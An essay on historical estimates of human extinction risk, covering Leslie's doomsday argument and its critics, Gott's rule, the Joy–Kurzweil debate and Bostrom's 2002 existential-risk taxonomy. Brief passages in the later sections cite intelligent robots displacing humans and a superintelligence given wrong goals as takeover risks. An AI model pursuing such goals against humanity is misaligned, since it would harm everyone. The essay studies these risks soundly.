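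Leslie did not explain to Smith how this consideration produced 30 percent rather than 10 or 60. One way to reconstruct the discount is to average two estimates of the risk, 98 percent if the future is settled and 5 percent if it is not, weighted by the probability of each case. An estimate of 30 percent then requires about a 27 percent chance that the future is settled, and an estimate of 40 percent requires about a 38 percent chance. A small change in an opinion about physics would therefore move the estimated risk of extinction by several percentage points.

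Other philosophers and physicists have doubted that indeterminism makes this difference. Bostrom did not accept it, though he discussed it only in a footnote. Ken Olum, a physicist at Tufts University, pointed out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) that whether the world is indeterministic depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the "many worlds" interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch, so short and long human histories could both be real. Defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it fails in that case. Olum thought it strange that the chance of a disaster should depend on the choice of interpretation, since the physical processes that might cause the disaster do not.

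### What Leslie said later

Leslie kept the argument for the rest of his career but became less willing to attach a percentage to it. In his 1999 paper on the risk of extinction, he endorsed a weakened form that allowed for a "probably indeterministic" world. He wrote that, despite all the dangers, humans "may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries". That wording fits a 70 percent chance of survival better than a 60 percent chance.

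Leslie sounded gloomier in a newspaper article of 4 October 2002, *'Doom soon' scenarios* (Leslie, 2002). Judging only by the dangers, he first put the chance of humanity surviving for millions of years at about 80 percent. After applying Carter's argument, he concluded that "doom soon" quite probably awaited the human race. He now defined "soon" as early enough for colonisation of the galaxy to have scarcely begun, which he said could well mean the next few centuries. He considered germ warfare the most likely cause.

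The 80 percent covers millions of years and the earlier 5 percent risk covers only five hundred, so both can be right, but only if the danger falls steeply after the first few centuries. A 5 percent risk repeated every five centuries would leave essentially no chance of lasting a million years. Leslie expected such a fall. In *Doomsday rings twice*, the philosopher Mogensen quotes Leslie's description of "the next one and a half centuries" as "a period of grave danger", with far better prospects for a species that came through it.

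In 2002, Leslie gave no percentage for the risk after taking the argument into account. The factor of about 8 implied by his book would raise a starting risk of 20 percent to 67 percent, which would fit the words "quite probably". The full factor of 1,000 would raise it to more than 99 percent, but he would presumably have chosen stronger words if he had believed that.

In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), Leslie conceded that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world. Two years later, in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he called the application of the principle "controversial" and claimed only that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". That claim is much weaker than a 30 percent risk of extinction within 500 years, because it is consistent with humans staying on Earth for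 another 100,000 years.

### Nobody drew us from an urn

William Eckhardt objected in papers of 1993 and 1997 that people don't receive their places in history at random, and Greenberg developed a version of this objection in his essay for the London Review of Books. The number on a ball is evidence of how many balls the urn holds only if every ball had an equal chance of being drawn. If balls 11 to 100 were out of reach, drawing ball 3 would be no evidence of whether they were there. Nobody chose Leslie at random from all past, present and future humans. He and everyone he could have consulted were alive when he wrote the book, so future humans had no chance of being drawn.

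Greenberg added a second condition, that the selected ball would have been in the urn on either hypothesis. Suppose an urn contains either all the balls from 1 to 100 or ten of them picked at random. Ball 3 has a 1 in 100 chance of being drawn in both cases, because it might be missing from the smaller set, so drawing it is no evidence of how many balls there are. Greenberg argued that birth ranks cannot meet both conditions. If you could have had any birth rank, including one in the far future, the second condition fails, because you might not have existed had humanity died out early. If you could only have been born when you were, the first condition fails, because your rank was not random.

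When Greenberg pressed him on this in a public exchange, Leslie replied that only the actual course of history mattered, and that you definitely exist in it. He argued that a vast future population would still make you exceptionally early, even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg answered that this assumes what Leslie had to prove. If your position was certain, Greenberg said, calling it unlikely that you are early only restates the claim that a large future population is unlikely.

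Bostrom gave a better defence of the reasoning with a thought experiment from Leslie's book. You are in an isolation chamber with amnesia and do not know your birth rank. You think it equally likely that few or many humans will ever live. If you then learned that your rank was too high for the smaller total, you would know that the total was large. By the rules of probability, learning that your rank was not too high must therefore raise the probability of the smaller total. This argument depends only on what you should believe while you are ignorant of your rank, and does not require that anyone drew you from an urn.

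Real people have never been in that position, since they learn roughly when they live along with everything else they know about history. Defenders of the argument answer with the self-sampling assumption, under which each observer should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers. Bostrom himself conceded that he could not find a hypothetical situation that would force a sceptic to apply this rule to birth ranks. Sober (2003) argued in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* that assumptions about sampling have testable consequences and therefore need evidence. *Against Self-Location* (2024) groups the doomsday argument with the claim that we probably live in a computer simulation. It argues that high and low credences in being simulated are equally permissible, since no physical process assigns people to real or simulated lives. By the same reasoning,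 Leslie's adjustment would be optional.

Even someone who accepts the rule must decide which observers to include. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that the same person can run one doomsday calculation for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. It concludes that a birth rank is only "slightly informative" about the total. Leslie believed the choice was harmless, because people may ask about whichever group interests them, just as they may ask how many red balls an urn contains. Bostrom disagreed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 percent chance that humans will die out before 2100, and that people who know the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humans do. That person is very early among people who know the structure of DNA but not especially early among humans, so the two groups give different probabilities for the same extinction date.

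The choice of group matters most if machines or heavily altered descendants replace humans. Bostrom observed that if such "posthumans" belong to a different group, the total number of humans could be small without a disaster, as long as the change to posthumans came before vastly more humans were born. Leslie counted replacement by computers as extinction, so on his definition the risk would still rise. He also thought machines that people would call "human" were unlikely within the next few centuries.

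Some objections are easier to answer. One is that a Cro-Magnon hunter could have used the argument and would have been badly wrong about how many people were still to come. But if every human who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth, 90 percent will be right, and the hunter is among the 10 percent who are wrong. The physicist Dennis Dieks and others argued that considering more hypotheses about the eventual number of humans could shrink the effect. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that anyone frightened during the Cuban missile crisis could have used the same trick to reassure themselves. The list of hypotheses has to reflect what people believe about the dangers.

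### Existing at all

Dieks also made a more serious objection in 1992, which several other physicists later developed. If humanity has a long and populous history, there are more people you could have been, so your existence is evidence for such a history. This exactly cancels the evidence against it from your low birth rank. Bostrom later gave the name "self-indication assumption" to the idea that your existence is evidence for a more populous history.

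Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, proved the cancellation. Let N be the total number of humans in some possible history. The chance that the history includes you is proportional to N, and your chance of having any particular rank within it is 1/N. The combined effect is:

new probability ∝ old probability × N × (1/N) = old probability

The adjustments for your existence and your birth rank cancel out for every history long enough to include that rank. In Bostrom's example, you begin with a 5 percent chance that the total number of humans ever born will be 200 billion rather than 200 trillion. Taking your existence into account lowers that chance to about 1 in 19,000, because the larger history has a thousand times as many people. Taking your rank into account then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which restores the original 5 percent.

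Kopf and his co-authors compared this to choosing a house at random from all the houses on two roads, one short and one long. The house is probably on the long road. But if it turns out to be the third house from the north end of its road, it is equally likely to be on either road, because each has exactly one such house.

Kopf and colleagues claimed that the doomsday argument is unnecessary if one starts with the probability of each history before assuming that one exists in it. They did not say the argument was wrong. Leslie's 5 percent appears to be such a starting probability, because it was a judgement about physical dangers, so on their view it should stay at 5 percent.

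Leslie had already considered the objection and rejected it. A person who holds a lottery ticket may reasonably suspect that many tickets were sold, because he would have existed with or without one. Leslie thought it wrong to reason about our own existence in the same way, as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with a better chance if more bodies were on the way.

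Olum tried to show that the principle does not need such souls. He took up a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie's reasoning gives heads a probability of 99 percent, while Olum's leaves it at 50 percent. Olum then described two versions that an experimenter could carry out with people who already exist. In one, she draws the subjects at random from a large pool. Being chosen is evidence for tails, and being in a low-numbered room cancels that evidence. In the other, she guarantees you a place however the coin lands, so a low room number is strong evidence for heads.

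Leslie's answer is correct for the second version. But the experimenter can't give the same guarantee to a thousand people if she might need only ten, so most of the subjects could not have it. Olum saw no reason to think that anyone's existence is guaranteed in that way. He also noted that Leslie's answer changes if God repeats the experiment many times. Both large and small groups then exist, and Leslie agreed that a person would probably be in a large one. Leslie also accepted that his probabilities for a single toss could differ from the bets that would win most over many tosses. Olum took this as a sign that something was wrong with the probabilities.

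The self-indication assumption also has an uncomfortable consequence. Bostrom imagined physicists about to run an experiment to decide between the last two candidate theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum accepted that the philosopher might be right. He also suggested that a theory might deserve a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would remove the advantage. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, judged Olum's defence of the assumption unsuccessful, though they thought one could consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument.

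Leslie's position has difficulties even if Olum's principle is rejected. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a nearby star has exploded, which would cause great damage on Earth but kill only some of its people. Governments firmly plan to colonise space if the star has exploded, and only then. Colonisation would multiply the eventual number of humans by 1,000, and by Leslie's reasoning people alive today should doubt that they are so early in human history. The plan would therefore lower the chance that the star has exploded from 90 percent to about 1 percent. Olum took this as good evidence that the reasoning was mistaken. Bostrom, who first raised cases of this type, thought them less absurd than they seem.

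The argument also depends on what we know about other civilisations. If we knew that the universe contained many short-lived and many long-lived species, and knew how many of each, the argument would leave the original probabilities unchanged, even under the self-sampling assumption. Most observers would belong to the long-lived species, which would offset our early rank within our own. Merely suspecting that aliens exist does not have this effect, because the argument would then give us reason to think that more of their civilisations are short-lived. Leslie denied that aliens needed to be counted. Olum objected that nothing in an unreachable part of the universe should affect how likely we are to survive.

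The existence objection weakens Leslie's figure the most, since it removes the whole increase and leaves 5 percent. The objection has problems, but Leslie's alternative, using his own fractions, gives about 98 percent unless he can justify a large discount, and he never derived one. The 30 percent is best understood as a personal compromise between applying the argument in full and ignoring it.

### Estimates made from the argument alone

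Gott used a simpler form of the argument to derive his range of 5,100 to 7.8 million more years from the species' age of 200,000 years. If you observe something at a moment that isn't special, there is a 95 percent chance that you are in the middle 95 percent of its lifetime. Its future should then last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

The same assumption gives a probability for any other period. If something has lasted A years, the chance that it will end within the next Y years is:

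Y / (A + Y)

For 500 years the result is 500/200,500, or about 0.25 percent. This is one-twentieth of Leslie's figure before he applied the doomsday argument, and less than a hundredth of his figure after it.

The doomsday argument usually makes people more pessimistic, but Gott's rule gives such a low risk here because the calculation counts years. Most of humanity's 200,000 years passed with very few people alive, so a random human is much more likely than a random year to fall in a crowded century. Gott also applied his rule to births. Olum reports that, with 70 billion births so far, this gives between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion still to come, and that the current birth rate is unlikely to last more than 19,000 years. Those figures imply about 142 million births a year, or 71 billion over five centuries. At that birth rate, the chance that humanity would end within 500 years is 71/(70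 + 71), or about 50 percent, which is 200 times the result from counting years.

In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), Fergus Simpson, a cosmologist at the University of Barcelona, put the risk of global catastrophe over the coming century at about 0.2 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the risk would be 18 percent over one century and 63 percent over five, though Simpson offered the rate only for the coming century. He averaged over the ways observers might be distributed through space and found that favoring universes with more observers then had no effect on the number of observers expected locally. If he is right, his version of the doomsday argument survives the objection made by Dieks and Olum.

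| Method | Yearly risk at present | Risk over 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule, counting years | 0.0005 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Gott's rule, counting births at the current rate | 0.2 percent | About 50 percent |
| Simpson's figure, held constant | 0.2 percent | 63 percent |

The table suggests why Simpson and Gott seem so far apart. Dividing a year's births by all past births gives 0.2 percent, while dividing one year by the age of the species gives 0.0005 percent. Simpson's figure is also for "catastrophe", a word that often covers events that leave survivors. The second and third rows have the same yearly risk, but the five-century totals differ because Gott's yearly risk falls as humanity survives longer, while the last row is calculated as if it didn't.

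Even if the total number of births is small, humanity could last a long time if the population falls a great deal or people live much longer. Bostrom calculated that with 12 billion people living for 80 years each, Gott's rule would give a 75 percent chance of extinction within 1,200 years. With a far smaller population, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years.

Critics of Gott's method objected most strongly to its neglect of other evidence. Someone who knows that terrorists will blow up Stonehenge tonight should not infer from its age that it will last for centuries. Gott later said that he had assumed a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range of lifetimes. Olum replied that this prior is implausible for any ordinary thing. With Gott's suggested upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years, someone watching the Berlin Wall go up would have given it only about a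 one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one and 100,000 years.

One of Gott's successes was the Berlin Wall. He saw it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell twenty years later, well within his predicted range. Olum tested the rule on Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. For a show that has been open for four days, the rule gives a 97.5 percent chance of closing within another 156 days. By Olum's count, only 78 percent of shows closed that quickly. The rule did better for longer-running shows, because their lifetimes happened to follow a pattern close to the one that makes the rule accurate.

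The past is a poor guide to the dangers on Leslie's list, because most of them are new. Humans survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, but that doesn't show they can survive with them. Olum made this point about all the technology with which humans could destroy themselves, arguing that it hardly matters how long they took to invent it or how many people died before they did. He thought the danger lay in the present period, when people have the means of destruction but lack good safeguards. Leslie's 5 percent involved guesswork, but it was an attempt to account for this danger, which Gott's 0.25 percent leaves out.

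## Joy, Kurzweil and the transhumanist debate, 1997 to 2001

Some of the closest readers of Leslie's book were on the Extropians mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. Transhumanists commonly hoped that humanity's successors would spread through the galaxy and vastly outnumber everyone born so far. The doomsday argument counts against any such future. On 13 July 1997 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, started a thread on the list titled *The Doomsday Argument*. He called the argument "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view".

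### What precautions could achieve

One member remarked that the doomsday argument works only if there are objective reasons to expect a disaster, so people can improve their odds by removing the dangers. *Re: The Doomsday argument* (Bostrom, 1997) partly agreed, because the result depends on the prior probability of doom as well as the size of the shift, and making nuclear war or grey goo less likely lowers that prior. But Bostrom was not sure that even a very low prior would keep doom from being almost certain.

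The table shows why he hesitated. It uses a Bayes factor of about 8, implied by Leslie's move from 5 to 30 percent, and one of 1,000, given by Leslie's fractions.

| Risk judged from the dangers alone | Risk after a factor of 8.1 | Risk after a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30 percent | 98 percent |
| 2.5 percent | 17 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 4 percent | 83 percent |
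| 0.05 percent | 0.4 percent | 33 percent |

Cutting the physical risk of extinction tenfold, from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, removes most of the overall risk if the factor is 8 but little of it if the factor is 1,000. For someone who accepts the full argument, survival becomes more likely than extinction only when the physical risk falls below about one in a thousand.

In August 1998 Bostrom (1998) told the list that people with little information should set their priors closer to fifty-fifty. With a prior of one half, even the smaller factor gives an 89 percent risk. But a lack of information justifies one half only if early and late extinction are the only two possibilities. Adding a third, such as humans turning into something else, would reduce the prior for each to one third.

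### Whether successors count as observers

Members of the list discussed Leslie's book again that month, and one pointed out that the argument is compatible with a long future if people live far longer and have few children. Bostrom (1998) replied in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"* that one should arguably count "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's life, rather than observers. Suppose 60 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years each, and the 6 billion now alive live for another million years without having children. Those 6 billion are not early in order of birth, but all human experience so far would be only 0.03 percent of the total, so the present would still be extraordinarily early.

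The same member suggested that most future minds might be "uploads", copies of human minds running on computers. In that case, people alive at the time could be about halfway through all the organic humans who would ever live. Bostrom asked why being organic was relevant.

The economist Robin Hanson thought it was relevant. He divided intelligent beings into biological ones, which live for decades at most, and "postbio" ones, which live for thousands or even billions of years. If we should only expect to be typical of biological beings, the argument suggests that biological beings won't last much longer, but it gives little evidence about how many successors will follow them. Bostrom answered that this depends on the reference class, the group from which you should regard yourself as a random sample. If the class includes both kinds, finding yourself biological is evidence that the successors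 will never vastly outnumber us. If the successors are too different from us to belong to the class, there might be "some kind of loophole for the transhumanist".

Hanson cited a passage in Leslie's book to support leaving successors out. Bostrom replied that the passage was about whether to leave out early ancestors, and that as far as he knew Leslie had never considered excluding successors for being too different.

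In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Hanson (1998) concluded that even a valid doomsday argument predicts "change" and not necessarily "doom", since our descendants might be different rather than dead. He also warned against defining "creatures like us" as anything at least as clever as we are. He thought a fair definition would exclude smarter creatures as well as duller ones.

Bostrom replied that "metamorphosis" was probably a viable alternative to doom, but that the choice of class needed a better basis than fairness. He proposed the amnesia thought experiment as a test. If you forgot your birthday, you could still put the chance that you were born in March at about 1 in 12. But you could not forget everything except that you are a material object, because nobody would be left to reason. You therefore can't treat yourself as a random sample of all material objects. The test excludes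 rocks from the class but does not settle whether posthumans belong in it. You could perhaps forget whether your brain was biological or electronic, but perhaps not whether you had a mind vastly greater than any human's.

Bostrom added that metamorphosis would also be awkward for transhumanists who hoped to live on into the posthuman world, probably because it is hard to leave your own later years out of the reference class. If those years are included, a person with a million posthuman years ahead should be surprised to still be in the first hundred.

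Hanson's essay of 27 August, *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, used an example to show how much the choice matters. An early human might be living in any of three miniature histories, all equally likely beforehand. In the first, humans die out at once and monkeys carry on. In the second, humans displace other life and then die out. In the third, they become spacefaring posthumans. The doomsday argument divides each history's probability by the number of observers in it.

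| Who counts as an observer | Observers in the three histories | Chance that humans die out at once |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1, 3 and 3 | 60 percent |
| Humans and posthumans | 1, 3 and 7 | 68 percent |
| Monkeys, humans and posthumans | 8, 6 and 10 | 32 percent |

Hanson printed 72 percent for the second row, but his formula, 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), gives 68 percent. Without the doomsday argument, the chance of early extinction is 33 percent. Counting posthumans makes early extinction look more likely because it adds observers to the third history. Counting monkeys has the opposite effect because they survive when humans die early.

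Hanson preferred to let "I" be any piece of matter, including a rock, which brings the answer back to 33 percent. Bostrom objected in *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument* that if you could equally have been a grain of sand, it would be extremely unlikely that you were an observer at all. He thought the question of what to include, such as whether to include posthumans, was perhaps the biggest problem left in anthropic reasoning.

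They also disagreed about the size of the effect. Hanson cited a calculation by Jonathan Oliver and Kevin Korb in which learning your birth rank lowers the expected number of humans by a factor of less than ten. Bostrom answered that this holds only in special cases. Suppose the total is equally likely to be any number up to a limit U, and your rank r is much smaller than U. Then:

expected total before learning r ≈ U/2

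expected total after learning r ≈ U / ln(U/r)

The expected total therefore falls by a factor of about ln(U/r)/2, which grows without bound as U grows, but very slowly. With a rank of 60 billion and a limit of 60 trillion, it falls from 30 trillion to about 8.7 trillion, a factor of 3.5. A factor of ten would require a limit nearly half a billion times the rank. The average is a poor guide to the risk, though. With the 60 trillion limit, and counting only totals large enough to include you, the chance that fewer than 200 billion people will ever live rises from 0.2 percent to 17 percent.

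### Two figures in Wired

Neither Bostrom nor Hanson estimated the probability of extinction in this exchange. In April 2000, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought two estimates to a much larger audience in his Wired magazine article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He asked how high the risks of extinction were and answered in one sentence with other people's figures. Leslie had concluded that the risk was "at least 30 percent", while the inventor Ray Kurzweil believed we had "a better than even chance of making it through".

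Joy left out Leslie's five-century horizon. He added in a note that the risk is substantially higher for anyone who accepts the doomsday argument, although Leslie said his 30 percent already allowed for it. Joy gave no estimate of his own, but pointed out that both figures omit "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction".

The two figures describe different events, although they look compatible because a better than even chance of survival means a risk below 50 percent. Kurzweil's remark comes from the epilogue to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and applies to any planet "approaching its pivotal century of computational growth", with the Earth as an example. He argued that once life evolves on a planet, a species that makes technology will follow, then computers, and then a merger of the species with its computers, unless the species destroys itself first. "Making it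 through" means reaching the merger. For the Earth, his estimate covers roughly the twenty-first century, a fifth of the period Leslie's covers.

Kurzweil defined failure as the destruction of the niche that a species and its technology occupy. He noted that a nuclear catastrophe on this scale might not kill all life on a planet, and his wording leaves open whether a few humans could survive one.

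He did not calculate his odds. He reasoned that intelligent life is probably plentiful, so many planets must already have failed, and some must be covered in "a vast sea of self-replicating nanobots", machines built at the scale of atoms. This argument gives no failure rate, because nobody has observed another planet with a technological species.

Kurzweil's case for optimism was mostly about accidents. He pointed out that engineers already wrote very reliable software for hospitals and aircraft, and that none of the world's tens of thousands of nuclear weapons had ever exploded in error. He admitted that this was "not entirely convincing" and thought the bigger danger was deliberate attack, about which a good record on accidents is little evidence. He relied on defences made with the same technologies to stop attacks, such as antiviral drugs and nanobots that hunt other nanobots. Joy objected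 that a shield of nanobots could itself attack the living world, as an immune system can attack the body.

### Robots, genes and nanotechnology

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three can copy themselves. He also expected individuals and small groups to be able to use these technologies, which would require knowledge rather than large factories or rare materials. He still considered nuclear weapons an extinction threat, but thought the world could remove that threat by keeping no more than 100 of them.

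Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in October 2000 with *Promise and Peril*, which put the three dangers in the order he expected them to arrive, with intelligent robots last.

| Technology | What Joy feared | When Joy expected it | Kurzweil's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | A plague, released by accident, by an army or by terrorists | Already "very far along" | Routine laboratories would soon be able to make such a pathogen |
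| Nanotechnology | Self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere | The key breakthrough "quite likely" by about 2020 | Self-copying machines at least one decade away, probably more than two |
| Robotics | Intelligent robots that copy themselves and displace humans | Possible by 2030 | Computers would match the brain's speed and memory by about 2020 |

Neither man gave a separate probability for machine intelligence. If these three dangers were the only ones, and equally serious, a better than even chance of surviving all of them would mean a risk of at most about 21 percent from each. But Kurzweil's list was longer, and its entries overlapped. He expected even large robots to copy themselves using nanotechnology, so a disaster with such robots would count under both robotics and nanotechnology.

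Joy drew on Moravec for his account of how robots might displace humans. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. Moravec thought taxes and laws could delay this, perhaps for a long time.

Joy based his date on computing power. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by 2030, which requires power to double every 18 months. But fast hardware is not enough to make a machine intelligent. Joy wrote that software was fragile and that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, so his argument lacks a step from computing power to intelligence. Kurzweil's argument included such a step, because he expected engineers to base the machines partly on the design of the human brain.

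Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Kurzweil wrote that he had helped alert Joy to the dangers and often defended him against people who thought such dangers impossible. But he argued that banning whole fields would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred narrow bans, for example on machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.

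He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, and put their damage at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. He accepted that these viruses are rarely deadly, but argued that people would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat. The comparison is still weak, because programmers improved their defences after each outbreak, and nobody would be left to learn from an outbreak that killed everyone.

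Kurzweil offered no new odds in his reply, and the dispute did not depend on them. Joy thought that even a possibility of extinction called for great caution, so a risk far below 30 percent would have been enough for him.

### Surviving by becoming a machine

In Kurzweil's forecast for 2099, there is no clear distinction between humans and computers. People have moved their minds into machines one brain region at a time, and those who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with brain cells. The law protects this minority. Kurzweil regarded the software people as humans who had survived.

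Joy doubted that people who became software would still be human. He thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that "on this path our humanity may well be lost". When he put his worry to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That may be true, but people could get used to the changes and still not be human at the end of them. Leslie counted the replacement of humans by computers as extinction, and his doubt about whether computers could be conscious would also apply to the people Kurzweil imagined living as software.

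Disagreement over whether the merged beings would be human can matter more than any disagreement about the dangers. Kurzweil allowed for only two outcomes, merger or destruction. If he had put the chance of merger at 60 percent (an invented figure), he would also have given humanity a 60 percent chance of surviving, because he counted the merged beings as human. Someone who accepted his whole forecast but denied that those beings were human would conclude that humans were almost certain to disappear, apart from the minority who kept their original brains.

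## Bostrom's lower bound of 25 percent, 2002

Joy feared that people who turned themselves into software would lose their humanity. Bostrom, who discussed these dangers with Joy, also worried that humans might never get the chance to change. In April 2001, at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he presented a paper on the ways humanity could fail. The Journal of Evolution and Technology published it as *Existential Risks* in 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale.

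Near the end of the paper, Bostrom gave his "subjective opinion" that setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided". He added that the best estimate might be considerably higher, but did not give one.

Bostrom gave no horizon for the figure. In the next paragraph he wrote that the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less" come from the activities of advanced civilisations. That period can't be assumed to apply to the 25 percent, because he was only saying which risks were largest, and some of the dangers in the paper, such as conquest by aliens, belong to the distant future. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, misstated the horizon of Leslie's starting estimate of 5 percent, giving it as 200 years instead of five centuries.

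### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons as an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover. He divided existential risks into four classes, taking some of the names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". His definitions of the classes rely on his idea of posthumanity, a society in which technology has greatly lengthened people's lives and increased their mental and physical abilities.

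| Class | What happens | Causes Bostrom named | How likely he thought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Ten, including nuclear war and engineered disease | Much likelier than a crunch |
| Crunch | Human life continues but never reaches posthumanity | Exhausted resources; a social order that stops progress; genetic decline in intelligence; technology that proves too difficult | "Much smaller" than a bang |
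| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives in a form that is a tiny part of what was possible and desirable | A takeover by a human mind running on a computer; a flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime | "Substantial" |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Evolution in a bad direction; conquest by aliens | "Significant" |

Each class also has an entry for something unforeseen.

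Because Bostrom included crunches, his category of existential disaster is much wider than extinction. If humans kept the technology of 2002 and lived in peace for another million years, he would have counted that as an existential disaster, although Leslie would have counted it as survival. Bostrom accepted that our chance of avoiding such a disaster would therefore be zero without technology. By the same definition, someone who thinks posthumanity is impossible should put the probability of existential disaster at 100 percent, however unlikely they think extinction is.

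Including shrieks makes the probability depend on values as well as forecasts. Bostrom conceded that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. If a good future has to include most of the people alive today, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in eighty years would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would have died by then. Bostrom left open whether to count this as a disaster.

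### The ranking of the bangs

Bostrom listed the bangs roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

| Rank | Bang | Bostrom's main point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Self-copying machines could eat or poison the living world |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | The effects on climate are uncertain, and future arsenals could be larger |
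| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation | If our world is a computer simulation, somebody could switch it off |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Its makers could give it the wrong goals |
| 5 | Genetically engineered disease | A virus could combine a long latency with high mortality |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Good engineering could prevent accidents, but an arms race might prevent good engineering |
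| 7 | Something unforeseen | Nobody can have thought of every danger |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Experiments could reveal dangers that present theories exclude |
| 9 | Natural disease | Travel and city life help diseases to spread |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | The risk is real but very small |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | Technology will, he hoped, be able to stop it in time |

Bostrom left out several dangers, including supernovae, supervolcanoes, air pollution and a gradual loss of fertility, because he thought them too unlikely to end the world. Leslie had listed versions of all four, along with Schopenhauer's pessimism, the view that it would be better not to exist. Bostrom replied that if this view were true, collective suicide would not be a disaster, and that humanity was extremely unlikely to kill itself by mistakenly believing it.

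Bostrom put the misuse of nanotechnology first because a destructive machine seemed much easier to design than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a period when attackers had the advantage. Governments would find it hard to control the technology during that period, for the same reasons that had worried Joy. Even after somebody built a defence that could stop terrorists, rival states could still use the technology against each other. Bostrom cited Mark Gubrud's argument that each state would then have strong reasons to keep adding weapons and to strike first. This reasoning covers what would happen once the machines existed and doesn't include a probability that anyone could build them.

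Bostrom ranked engineered disease below nanotechnology and superintelligence, although he had better evidence for it. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Some scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers had published their work, and Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep such information secret. The experiment doesn't show that a virus could reach every human community, but no comparable experiment existed for nanotechnology or superintelligence.

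The order also doesn't show how much more likely Bostrom thought one risk was than the next. He called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the risks of the twenty-first century, yet ranked nuclear war second of eleven. The two could be consistent if he thought the misuse of nanotechnology was far more likely than anything else on the list.

### Subtracting the risks from one

Bostrom described a direct method of estimating humanity's chance of becoming posthuman. It assigns a probability to each way of failing, adds the probabilities together and subtracts the sum from one:

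chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Adding the probabilities is valid only if the ways of failing are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can both happen. Wars and epidemics can both happen, but only one danger can be the first to permanently ruin humanity's future. The sum is therefore correct if each p is the chance that a particular danger is the first to do so.

Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 15 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that nanotechnology later has a 15 percent chance of doing so if humanity survives the war. The chance that nanotechnology is the cause is then 0.85 × 15, or 12.75 percent. Adding this to the 15 percent for nuclear war gives a total risk of 27.75 percent, whereas adding 15 and 15 would give 30. Bostrom ranked the bangs by how likely each was "to cause" extinction, which suits adding the chances that each is the cause.

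Bostrom did not carry out the calculation. He ranked the risks without giving probabilities, so nobody can reconstruct the 25 percent from his paper. He did list some of what he would have needed to know, such as how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against nanobots than to build a nanobot that survives in the wild, and whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

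In their 2020 review of such estimates, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended dividing the total risk into mutually exclusive threats so that other people can see the reasoning and update one part of it. They were disappointed that researchers so rarely did this, since it takes little extra effort.

### The Great Filter and past survival

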